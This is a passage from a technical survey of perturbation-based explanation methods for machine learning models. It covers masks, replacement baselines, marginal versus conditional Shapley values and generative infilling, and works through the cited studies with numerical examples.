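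The formula for turning outputs into scores mattered little when there were many masks, even though it is usually what distinguishes one named method from another. With only 50 random masks, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP fell to 6.8. A likely reason is that fitting a surrogate for 49 regions requires estimating 49 coefficients and a constant, so 50 runs provide no extra data to average out the noise.

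Superpixels improved the maps in this test, contrary to what Petsiuk and colleagues had suggested. Per-pixel scoring gives each pixel a blend of the scores of nearby regions, weighted by how strongly each mask dimmed that pixel. It helped by about 2 points on the grid but by less than 1 on superpixels. Despite the paper's title, the evidence on soft edges is indirect. Per-pixel scoring depends on soft edges, but every mask in the study had them, so there was no hard-edged version to compare.

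Pihlgren and Främling also tried a sampling order modelled on Kernel SHAP's default, which begins with masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything. Even with Kernel SHAP's own formula and the largest budget, this order scored worse than random masks (18.8 compared with 24.0). With 49 regions, 8,000 runs in that order only reach masks that hide at most three regions or leave at most three visible. The grading may favour random masks somewhat, since it also hides large parts of the image at once, so the result doesn't show that random masks estimate Shapley values better.

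### Searching for the best mask

Random sampling tries many combinations without looking for any in particular. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead search for one small region whose loss does the most damage. Their mask m has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it, usually with a heavily blurred version. The search minimises

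λ × (total amount hidden) + output score of the masked image,

where λ sets the price of hiding another pixel. It starts from a small circle in the middle of the image and adjusts the mask 300 times, each time following the gradient of this sum. It therefore needs fewer runs than random sampling but also needs access to the model's gradients, which LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE do not.

Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. Their preservation game searches for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is blurred. Using both games distinguishes the maximum from the product, which the Shapley value could not do. For the maximum, keeping one input is enough to preserve the output, but deletion has to remove both. The product is preserved only if both inputs are kept, so removing either one is enough for deletion. The drawback is that a preservation mask for the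 maximum would keep one input and drop the other, although the two are interchangeable, so the model may still use an area outside the mask.

The deletion game has a more serious problem if the mask can take any shape. On one photograph, the search produced a mask with structured swirls around the rim of a cup. On another, the mask had sharp marks in the sky and left the pole, which was the object, uncovered. The search minimises the score plus a penalty that depends only on the amount hidden, so removing a whole object incurs a large penalty. Neural networks also respond erratically to certain small patterns that rarely occur in natural photographs, and following the gradient leads to these patterns. People construct adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, in the same way. Such a mask shows a real weakness of the network but not what it relied on in the original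 photograph.

Fong and Vedaldi restricted the search for a mask in three ways. They shifted the image at random by a few pixels relative to the mask, so that a pattern had to work in several positions. They learned a coarse mask of 28×28 values and enlarged it, which rules out fine detail. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values. Blurring the hidden regions helps too, because flat colour and noise make it easier to create sharp contrasts. As a check, they smoothed the finished masks for 5,000 images, converted them to on-or-off shapes and applied them with blur, noise and a constant colour. The scores fell quickly with all three, which would be unlikely if the masks relied on one delicate pattern.

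The amount hidden, the roughness of the mask and the output score have no common unit, so there is no natural way to weight the penalties against the score, and different weights produce different masks. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) make this criticism of the earlier method in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, and they fix how much of the image the mask keeps instead of trading it off against the score. Among all sufficiently smooth masks that keep, say, 10% of the image, they look for the one with the highest output score. They repeat the search for several areas and report the smallest area whose score reaches a chosen threshold, such as the score of the whole image.

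To hold the area fixed, the method sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest and compares them with a target list. For a mask of ten pixels that should keep 20%, the target is eight zeros followed by two ones. The search penalizes the squared distance from that list so heavily that the exact size of the penalty hardly affects the result. A separate construction limits how fast the mask can change from pixel to pixel, which keeps out the fine patterns. Each search takes 1,600 steps, and the method normally searches six areas, for a total of 9,600 steps, more than the number of runs in a RISE map.

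Because the areas are comparable, Fong and colleagues could check whether showing more of the image always raised the score. Up to the smallest sufficient area, it did for 98.45% of the ImageNet photographs they tested. Beyond that area, showing more can lower the score. In a picture of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole. They also say that no smaller mask can reach the threshold, which is a much stronger claim than that one sufficient region exists. The claim is true of the best possible masks, but a gradient search can stop at a mask that is only better than similar masks, so it may miss a smaller sufficient region.

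## Fixed replacement values and how they change the ranking

LIME, RISE and occlusion choose what to hide in different ways, but each must replace what it hides, usually with a constant such as black or zero. In the loan example, the choice of replacement value changed the size and even the sign of an attribution. It can also reverse a ranking of features, as a very simple model can show.

The model f = 3x1 + 2x2 outputs 11 at the input (1, 4). Replacing x1 with 0 lowers the output by 3 and replacing x2 with 0 lowers it by 8, so x2 ranks first. If the two features average −3 and 3 in the data, and those averages are the replacement values instead, the output falls by 12 and 2, so x1 ranks first. The ranking changes only because the replacement values do, since the model's features don't interact, its output never flattens out, and it applies the same formula to unusual inputs as to any other.

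In a linear model, the effect of replacing feature i is always

weight(i) × (value(i) − replacement(i)).

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) give this formula in *Carefully choose the baseline* and point out that weight × value is the special case where the replacement is zero. Shapley values and integrated gradients reduce to the same formula on a linear model, so with those methods the ranking still depends on the replacement value. Both rankings are correct, because x2 accounts for most of the difference between this input and (0, 0), while x1 accounts for most of its difference from the average input.

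What "replace it with zero" means depends on how a feature is scaled. Researchers often standardise their data before training by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its spread. Zero then stands for the average, as Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) note for weather and climate models in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. An analyst who sets x1 and x2 to zero after standardising them gets scores of 12 and 2 instead of 3 and 8. Units matter too, since zero is the freezing point of water in Celsius but absolute zero in kelvin.

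### What each constant compares, and what it misses

A feature that already equals its replacement value gets an attribution of zero whatever the model does, because replacing it leaves the input unchanged. The choice of constant therefore determines which features in a given input the method cannot measure.

| Replacement | The comparison it makes | What gets little or no attribution |
|---|---|---|
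| Black | The area with no light in it | Black objects, shadows, dark lettering |
| Mid-grey | The area in a neutral tone | Roads, concrete, overcast sky |
| Dataset mean | A typical value | Features close to their average |
| Blur | The same area without fine detail | Smooth areas and plain colours |
| Random noise over the full range | An arbitrary value | Pixels that happen to draw a value near their own |
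| Random noise around the actual value | A slightly different value | Features that matter only when they change a lot |
| Most distant colour | Nearly the opposite value | No colour entirely, but mid-tones change least |
| A fixed category in a table | A case from that category | Cases already in that category |

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, use integrated gradients to show that pixels already equal to the replacement value get no attribution. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between a pixel's value and its replacement, so with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get none. Occlusion with a black patch has the same problem, although black pixels next to a white marking can get some attribution because patches that cover them also cover part of the marking.

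Sturmfels and colleagues also give a medical example in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and the analyst uses zero to represent a missing reading. Occlusion would attribute none of the predicted risk to blood sugar for a patient whose reading was actually zero, even though that level would be fatal. For everybody else, it would compare an ordinary reading with a fatal one, so normal blood sugar could look like the most important feature for a healthy person.

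Using the dataset mean avoids fatal readings, but the mean may also be an impossible value. If half the customers in a table own their homes and half rent, coded 1 and 0, the mean is 0.5, which matches no customer. Higgs and colleagues warn that an average state of the weather may likewise never occur.

Sturmfels and colleagues point out that blurring gives more importance to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Clear sky barely changes when blurred, so it would seem to have almost no importance even if a classifier recognised aeroplanes by the blue around them. Replacing pixels with noise doesn't favour any particular colour, but the results vary from one draw to the next. If the noise is centred on the actual value, its average effect in the linear example is zero for both features, because the rises and falls cancel.

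Sturmfels and colleagues tried replacing each pixel with the most distant colour so that every pixel would change. Each pixel value moves to whichever end of its range is further away. However, the result resembles a photographic negative and keeps much of the information in the original image. A mid-grey pixel can also move only half as far as a black one, which limits its attribution for a reason unrelated to the model.

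In tabular data, the problem often comes from how categories are coded as numbers. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) note in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* that zero doesn't represent a missing value in a column whose categories are numbered 0 to 3. If 0 stands for "nurse" in a column of occupations, replacing values with zero compares every applicant with a nurse, and occupation appears unimportant for nurses because their value doesn't change. A category such as "unknown" is closer to absence, but only if it appeared in the model's training data.

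### One prediction against four baselines

Mamalakis and colleagues explained a single climate prediction four times, changing only the baseline. They used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. They trained a small neural network to predict each year's global mean temperature, averaged over all the simulations, from one simulation's temperature map of 10,512 grid cells. The network had to pick out the warming that the simulations share and ignore random variation between them. The prediction they explained was 15.4°C, based on one simulation's map of 2022.

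| Baseline map | Network's output for it | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
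| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The Himalayas are very important when the baseline is the nineteenth-century climate, but not when it is a frozen planet. The three baselines taken from simulated climates agree fairly well with one another, but the result from the zero map differs from them, and no map like it occurred in the data.

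The maps also illustrate both parts of the linear formula, since an input that differs greatly from the baseline gets little attribution if the network gives it little weight. The Arctic warms strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022 but gets little attribution, and a strong El Niño pattern in the 2025 map gets none.

These results come from integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks. The two methods gave almost identical maps. Mamalakis and colleagues did not run occlusion, but they describe the task as semi-linear, so occlusion would probably have given similar maps with the same baselines.

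### Tests on photographs and tables

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on Inception V4, an image classifier with over 80% accuracy on ImageNet. They computed attributions for 1,000 correctly classified photographs, using integrated gradients or a version averaged over many baselines. They then removed the highest-ranked pixels by blurring them or replacing them with a mean value, and measured how far the logit of the correct class fell. They rated a baseline higher if the logit fell faster.

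Baselines drawn from the training photographs or from uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring. But when the test removed a box around the centre of each map's attributions, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random noise. This is probably because, as Sturmfels and colleagues suggest, the main object usually sits in the middle of the photograph, so even a meaningless map can have its centre there. They do not name a best baseline.

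Haug and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five tables with between 11 and 561 features, covering physical activity, card fraud, crime, spam and reoffending. They tested six baselines: a constant, the expected value over a sample of training data, blur, Gaussian noise, uniform noise and the most distant case. They then masked the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how far the F1 score, which combines a classifier's false alarms and misses, fell.

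The constant, expected-value, blurred and Gaussian baselines did well on average. Uniform noise and the most distant baseline often did little or no better than a random control. The result for uniform noise contradicts the one on photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise gives unrealistic values in tables with many kinds of column, and that attributions may improve as the baseline gets closer to the distribution of the data.

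The four good baselines may have been similar in practice. Haug and colleagues had standardised the continuous features, so if their constant was zero, it equalled the mean and nearly matched the expected value. Because a table's columns have no natural order, Haug and colleagues averaged the blurred baseline over 1,000 orders. This replaces a feature with roughly the average of the other columns, which is also near zero in standardised data. They report that the constant and blurred baselines performed almost identically.

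Only part of this evidence concerns removal. All of the attributions for photographs came from gradients, and pixels were removed only in the test. On the tables, Kernel SHAP explained a support vector machine by replacing features with the baseline. The other three methods (integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP) explained a neural network with one hidden layer, using gradients or differences passed back through the network. Kernel SHAP also did worse with every baseline on the tables with the most features, where Haug and colleagues could not run enough combinations. Both studies show that the baseline affected which features ranked highest strongly enough to change the test results, but neither reports how much the ranking changed, for example as a correlation between two rankings.

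Tests of feature rankings also need a replacement value, and the choice can favour some rankings over others. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear models, using a test that removes features in ranked order and measures how fast the output falls. Occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients give the best possible order when the test replaces features with zero, but the plain gradient does when the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature. In the linear example, this noise changes the output by an average of 1.5 for x1 and 1 for x2, whatever their values, so the order depends only on the weights. On a ResNet-50 classifier, changing the replacement value changed how more than 15 attribution methods ranked against each other.

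### A black patch over farmland

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, describe an aerial image that a network labelled "agricultural land" with a probability of 0.90. They covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, and the probability rose to 0.99. Under occlusion, this part of the farmland would therefore count as evidence against the label. When they blacked out most of the image, the probability was still 0.38.

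Farmland filled much of the picture, so plenty of it was still visible to the network. That explains why the probability didn't fall, but not why it rose. Klotz and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the black baseline, which creates images unlike those in training. The rectangle may also have hidden something that counted against farmland, and one image isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

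Satellites also record bands outside visible light, where black has no sensible meaning. Klotz and colleagues point out that some near-infrared radiation is always present and that a thermal reading of zero is physically meaningless.

They also measured how the replacement value affects the reliability of a test that removes image segments in ranked order. On satellite images with ten bands, the test's reliability was 0.64 out of 1 with the mean, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with uniform noise. Removing the least relevant segments first, again with the mean, raised it to 0.75, so the order of removal mattered more than the replacement value. They recommend the mean for these tests, but kept a baseline of 0 for the occlusion maps in their main comparison because they wanted to evaluate common settings.

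### Neutral, typical or chosen

One of three main views is that a baseline should be neutral for the model. For a classifier, this means an input that gets the same probability for every class, or one on the boundary between two classes. A plain image may look empty to a person but not be neutral for the model. Picard and colleagues filled whole images with each of several common baselines and found that the classifier still predicted some class confidently for most of them. So they search for an image that sets all the inputs to the model's last layer to zero. The resulting images differ greatly between models.

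The linear example shows a weakness in this view. Let f be the logit of one class minus the logit of the other, so that an output of 0 means even odds. Both (0, 0) and (−2, 3) are neutral baselines, but the effects are 3 and 8 when measured from (0, 0), and 9 and 2 when measured from (−2, 3). The effects sum to 11 from any neutral baseline, but their ranking depends on which one is used. This is a counterexample to the claim by Mamalakis and colleagues, who argue that one uninformative baseline should be enough for classification because the classes already supply the contrast. A further problem is that occlusion replaces only one patch at a time, so the model never receives the whole neutral image.

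Others prefer a baseline that is typical of the data. In the example, this baseline is (−3, 3), which gives effects of 12 for x1 and 2 for x2. The results on tables and the recommendation for satellite images both tend to support this choice. The analyst still has to decide which data the baseline should represent. If the features average −3 and 3 over all a bank's customers but 0 and 0 at one branch, x1 ranks first with the bank-wide baseline and x2 ranks first with the branch baseline.

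The remaining view is that the user should choose the baseline to match the comparison she wants explained. If she asks why this case scored 11 when another case, at (2, 1), scored 8, the effects are −3 for x1 and 6 for x2. x2 more than accounts for the difference, and x1 reduces it. Mamalakis and colleagues also used their four climate maps to answer specific questions of this kind. For weather forecasts, Higgs and colleagues suggest using the usual conditions for the date, a reference forecast, or another run of the same forecast as the baseline.

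The freedom to choose a contrast also allows abuse. A bank could play down its reliance on x1 by comparing every rejected applicant with someone whose x1 was nearly the same. Still, a neutral or typical baseline is also a contrast with a particular input that somebody has to pick. The case for a chosen contrast seems strongest where the features have a meaning of their own, as in tables and forecasts. Photographs are harder, because a patch of fur has no obvious alternative.

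### Running several baselines

When no single contrast stands out, the analyst can run several and report how much the attributions vary.

| Replacement values | Effect of x1 | Effect of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero: (0, 0) | 3 | 8 |
| Average: (−3, 3) | 12 | 2 |
| Another case: (2, 1) | −3 | 6 |
| Spread | −3 to 12 | 2 to 8 |

These three runs don't support any overall ranking. Feature x2 raised the output in every comparison, while the sign of x1's effect depends on the comparison. Averaging the runs would hide this dependence. The zero and mean rows average 7.5 for x1 and 5 for x2, which puts x1 clearly first even though the two rows rank the features differently. Those averages are also the effects of a single replacement with (−1.5, 1.5), which none of the runs used.

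For images, a single replacement colour leaves pixels that already have that colour unchanged. Running both black and white ensures that every pixel changes in at least one run, since no pixel is both. Each colour needs its own set of altered images, so a map that needs 729 with one colour needs 2,187 with three.

A report should give the replacement value next to the map, in the units of the original data, because "zero" may mean a black pixel, the average value or the freezing point. Sarpong and Commey likewise want authors to state the assumptions behind any attribution. Comparisons between methods should also use the same baseline. Otherwise, as Mamalakis and colleagues warn, a difference between baselines can be mistaken for a disagreement between methods. For example, an occlusion map made with black patches and a SHAP map made with average values could differ even on a linear model,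 where the two methods agree exactly when they use the same baseline.

Agreement across several constants is only partly reassuring, because black, grey and white squares all have the same straight edges. A classifier that reacts to the square itself may react the same way to all three.

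## Replacement values drawn from data or from a generative model

A constant compares the input with one alternative, and that alternative may never occur in practice. The analyst can instead draw many replacement values, run the model on each and average the outputs. The effect of feature i is then

a(i) = f(x) − average of f(x with feature i replaced by a sampled value).

Averaging the outputs over sampled replacements can give a different result from replacing the feature with its average. If half of the bank's loan applicants have no missed payments and half have six, the mean is three, which reaches the cap, so replacing an applicant's five missed payments with the mean leaves her score unchanged. But half of the sampled replacements would be zeros, each of which lowers her score by 60, so the average effect is 30. Sampling also avoids impossible values, such as 0.5 for home ownership,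 because every value drawn belongs to somebody in the data.

### Marginal and conditional sampling

The analyst still has to decide how to draw the values. Marginal replacement draws from the feature's overall distribution and ignores the other features, usually by copying the value from a random row of the data. Conditional replacement draws only values that are plausible given the features left in place. If p(v) is the share of cases with value v, the two effects are

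marginal: a(i) = f(x) − Σ p(v) × f(x with i = v)

conditional: a(i) = f(x) − Σ p(v | the other features) × f(x with i = v),

where each sum runs over all values v.

In the trout study, marginal replacement could again produce streams that cannot exist. Conditional replacement would allow only Froude numbers that fit the stream's depth and speeds, so the input would barely change and its attribution would be close to zero. Sarpong and Commey point out that, in general, the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

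Both methods can also hide several features. The behaviour u(S) is then the average output when the features in S keep their values and the rest vary. Marginal replacement normally copies all the hidden values from the same row of data, so they are consistent with each other but may not be consistent with the visible ones.

### Two identical features

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which the two approaches disagree. Two features, x1 and x2, are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model is f = x1, so it ignores x2. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1.

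Under marginal replacement, x1 becomes 0 half the time, which lowers the average output to ½, so x1 has an effect of ½. Changing x2 does not change the output. Under conditional replacement, x2 = 1 implies that x1 = 1, so the only plausible replacement for x1 is the value it already has, and both features have an effect of 0.

Shapley values also use the outputs with both features hidden. Under conditional replacement, u is ½ when both features are hidden and 1 otherwise. The feature revealed first therefore adds ½ and the second adds nothing, so each gets ¼ when averaged over the two orders.

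| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, one feature at a time | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional, one feature at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal, Shapley values | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional, Shapley values | ¼ | ¼ |

Conditional replacement thus gives either no credit to the feature the model uses or half the credit to a feature it doesn't use. Marginal replacement gives the answer most people would expect, but it requires running the model on (0, 1), an input that never occurs.

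### The case for marginal replacement

Researchers have argued over this choice since at least 2019, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls it "a source of controversy". Marginal replacement is also called "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional replacement is also called "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the set of inputs that can occur.

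Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement as an experiment on a computer program. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number entered into the program. A person's height and weight are related, but an analyst can enter a new height and leave the weight unchanged. If she fixes some inputs and draws the others from their usual joint distribution, regardless of the fixed values, the average output is exactly what the marginal formula gives. She needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, not what causes what in the world.

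On this view, conditional replacement confuses learning a value with setting it. Learning that x2 is 1 raises our estimate of the output because it reveals x1, but setting x2 to 1 does not change the output. Giving x2 credit is still consistent with the Shapley rule that a player who contributes nothing gets zero. That rule applies to u, whether or not f uses x2, and u rises from ½ to 1 when x2 becomes known.

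Lundberg and Lee defined their values with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider marginal replacement correct and the conditional definition wrong, and they wanted to discourage others from "improving" the software with better estimates of the conditional averages.

Their numerical evidence adds little to the argument. They compared both approaches on linear models, taking the true attribution to be weight × (value − average), and marginal replacement came closer to it. But marginal replacement computes exactly this quantity on a linear model, so the comparison would have favored it whichever approach was right.

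### The case for staying on the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is largely arbitrary, because training never tested it there. In the example, the models x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 give the same output for every case that can occur. At (1, 1), the marginal Shapley values of the two features are ½ and 0 for the first model, 0 and ½ for the second, and ¼ and ¼ for the average. The conditional Shapley values are ¼ and ¼ for all three models.

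This freedom lets a developer hide what a model depends on. Frye and colleagues trained a network on records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when only the entry for sex changed. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

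A defender of marginal replacement can answer that the second network really doesn't respond to the entry for sex. It presumably gets the same information from other columns. The analyst can check separately whether its predictions differ between men and women by comparing the average prediction for each group. She can't tell from a conditional value whether the model uses the column or reaches the same result without it. But an auditor who looked only at marginal values would wrongly conclude that the second network had lost the original's link with sex.

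A test on artificial data is harder to dispute. Frye and colleagues generated rows of 20 features, where every feature in a row was a noisy reading of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In one row in a hundred, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made the row an outlier. A model learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy. They counted an explanation as correct if those five features had the five highest Shapley values. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was almost no noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement produced far fewer errors.

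The replacement itself was the cause, because copying values from another row often mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which creates the kind of conflict the model had learned to detect. The analyst is then explaining one outlier by comparing it with others she has created. Conditional replacement had an advantage here that it rarely has in practice, because the researchers knew the exact distribution and could sample from it directly.

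### When the answer depends on the purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. In their view, marginal replacement suits studying a particular model, and conditional replacement suits using a model to learn about the world.

For the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This had to happen because the model was linear in the log-odds, so each feature's marginal value was exactly the drop in log-odds from replacing that feature with its average.

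For the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional Shapley values identified more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did, because they gave some of the credit to genes the lasso had left out. This is useful to a biologist who wants candidates for further tests.

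However, Chen and colleagues got similar results by keeping marginal replacement and changing the model. They used an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features. It took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. This weakens the case for conditional replacement even where it seems most suitable.

They also predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit, and the other features' shares shrank. So a conditional attribution depends on which features the analyst chooses to include in the explanation, even if the model doesn't use them.

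In the loan example, paying off a debt may also alter the applicant's credit score and monthly costs, but marginal replacement holds these fixed. Conditional replacement varies them according to past correlations, which needn't reflect cause and effect. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes fixing the known features by intervention and letting the others respond according to real-world cause and effect. For the two identical features, this gives x2 a value of ¼ if x2 causes x1, and 0 if x1 causes x2 or if something else causes both. The analyst must know the causal structure to do this, a requirement that Janzing and colleagues avoided by intervening only on the program's inputs.

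The purpose of the analysis seems a better guide to choosing between marginal and conditional replacement than any general rule. An engineer checking whether a program reads a certain column needs marginal replacement. Someone asking how much a feature reveals about the output, when the other features may reveal the same thing, needs conditional replacement. Covert and colleagues' probabilistic argument for conditional replacement fits this second question. If the model's output is the true probability of an outcome given all the features, then averaging that output over plausible values of the hidden features gives the true probability given only the visible ones.

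Frye and colleagues checked this with a survey of drug use. They explained a model that used people's answers about ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD. They then trained a new model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The results agreed with the conditional values for the original model, which suggests that those values described the data at least as much as they described the model.

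### Estimating the plausible values

Marginal replacement requires only other rows of the data, while conditional replacement requires knowing which values are plausible given the other features. This can rarely be read directly from the data. In the drug survey, the researchers could look up people who had given the same answers because there were only ten yes-or-no questions. With a few continuous features, such as income and age, there may be no two people who match.

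One option is to assume the data follow a simple distribution, such as a multivariate normal, and calculate the conditional values from the averages and correlations, as Chen and colleagues did. Another is to train a generative model to produce realistic values for whatever is missing. Frye and colleagues tried this, as well as a shortcut that generates no values.

The shortcut is to train a second network to predict the original model's output for a full row when a special code replaces each hidden value. Several full rows may share the same visible values, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the model's outputs for those rows, which is the conditional average the analyst wants. The table gives the squared errors that Frye and colleagues report.

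| Data | Values from other rows | Generative model | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Abalone measurements | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Census income | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

The error can't reach zero, because the visible features don't fully determine the output. For the drug survey, the lowest possible error was 0.0436, which the second network almost matched. The network also required about a tenth as many runs of the original model as the generative approach. But the analyst needs a new network for each model, whereas one generative model can serve all the models trained on the same data. The errors measure only how well each method estimates the conditional average, so they don't show that the conditional average is the right thing to estimate.

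### Prediction difference analysis

Conditional replacement suits photographs because nearby pixels are closely related. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) adapted prediction difference analysis to images. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had proposed the method in 2008 for single features. Their 2017 version resembles occlusion with a sliding patch, but it fills the patch with sampled content instead of grey.

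1. Choose a patch of 10×10 pixels and the 14×14 square around it.
2. Draw ten new versions of the patch from a normal distribution, given the pixels in the surrounding border.
3. Run the classifier on each version and average the probability of the class.
4. Subtract the logarithm of the new odds from that of the original odds, using base 2.
5. Repeat for every position, and average overlapping patches as in occlusion.

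If hiding a patch lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and the patch scores 2. Odds keep growing as the probability approaches 1, so they flatten less than probabilities do.

The method conditions on a narrow border because a pixel depends most on its neighbours, and a distribution over small squares is much easier to learn than one over whole photographs. Zintgraf and colleagues also tried marginal replacement, with patches copied from the same position in other photographs. This gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their surroundings, while the conditional maps concentrated more on the object. The comparison is based on looking at examples, and its result partly follows from the definition, because a pixel that its neighbours predict well gets a low conditional score even if the classifier relies on it, just as both identical features got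 zero.

The maps were slow to compute, taking 20 minutes per image with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG on a graphics processor. A 10×10 patch has 46,225 possible positions in a 224×224 image, so drawing ten samples at each requires over 460,000 runs of the network, compared with 729 for the occlusion map described earlier.

### Searching with a generator

A two-pixel border around a missing patch can show how a colour continues, but not that the patch contained an eye. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, instead used an inpainter, a network trained to fill holes in photographs using everything outside the hole. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability of being hidden. It samples masks from these probabilities, fills the holes, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities by following the gradient.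 FIDO takes about a minute to produce a map, far less than prediction difference analysis, because it searches for one good region instead of testing every position.

Fong and Vedaldi described searching for either the smallest region to delete or the smallest region to keep. Chang and colleagues found more meaningless marks in the deletion maps. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because anything that raises the probability of one of the other 999 classes lowers that of the chosen class. They therefore searched for the smallest region to keep that supports the chosen class, and compared six ways of filling in the rest of the image.

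| Filling | Crop score | Error in locating the object |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Inpainter | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The crop score comes from cutting out the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarging it and running the classifier on it. A lower score means a smaller box or a more confident classification. The inpainter did best by this measure and worst at locating the object. Chang and colleagues say that FIDO marks only the few pixels that matter, including useful context such as the net around a fish. They therefore didn't expect its maps to match boxes drawn around whole objects.

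A less favourable explanation for the small maps is that the inpainter restores what was removed. If it can rebuild a goose from its head, the search needs to keep only the head, and the map will be small whatever the classifier relies on. The average of nearby pixels, which can't rebuild anything, located objects better than any other filling.

### Fillings that restore the evidence

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found signs of this problem when they gave the same inpainter photographs of birds with everything except the bird removed. It painted feathers and beaks into the background, because it had been trained to fill holes inside scenes, not to invent a scene around an object. They therefore used the inpainter only for deletion, which Chang and colleagues had rejected. They added it to the sliding patch,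 LIME and a modified version of Fong and Vedaldi's search. They report that the new maps were at least as accurate as the originals on three common tests, and less sensitive to the methods' settings.

They also removed the bird from 1,000 photographs in four ways and counted how often a classifier still named the right species.

| Filling for the bird's outline | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 92.3% |
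| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that inpainting removes the bird more effectively than blur or grey. But noise, which is unrealistic, gave an even lower count. A low count can mean that the evidence is gone or that the filling has confused the classifier, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

The classifier recognised a freight car in one of their photographs with a probability of 0.832. When LIME greyed out the background and left the car visible, the probability fell to 0.003. This would make the background look essential, but the unnatural grey is a more likely cause. The probability fell less when the background was inpainted instead. But when the sliding patch covered part of the car, the inpainter filled that part back in, which made it appear less important.

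A poor generator caused the stray feathers, but even a good one should redraw the freight car, because when part of a car is visible, the rest of it is the most plausible thing to find under the patch. Chang and colleagues note that their method is only as good as its generator, and expect it to improve as generators do. Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in many small steps, now fill holes far more convincingly than the inpainters of 2018. They should produce fewer stray feathers in the sky, but they will redraw the car just as readily. The analyst can prevent the redrawing by hiding the whole object, but only if she already knows what the object is.

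Filling the patches also takes time. Agarwal and Nguyen used a 29×29 patch with a stride of 3, which gives 4,356 positions. They report that filling one 512×512 image takes 0.2 seconds. At that rate, the fillings alone would take about 14 minutes per map, though smaller images should take less time.

### Averaging over words

For text, a language model can supply plausible replacements. In a procedure called input marginalisation, the analyst replaces a word with each alternative, weights the outputs by each alternative's probability in that context, and subtracts the weighted average from the original output.

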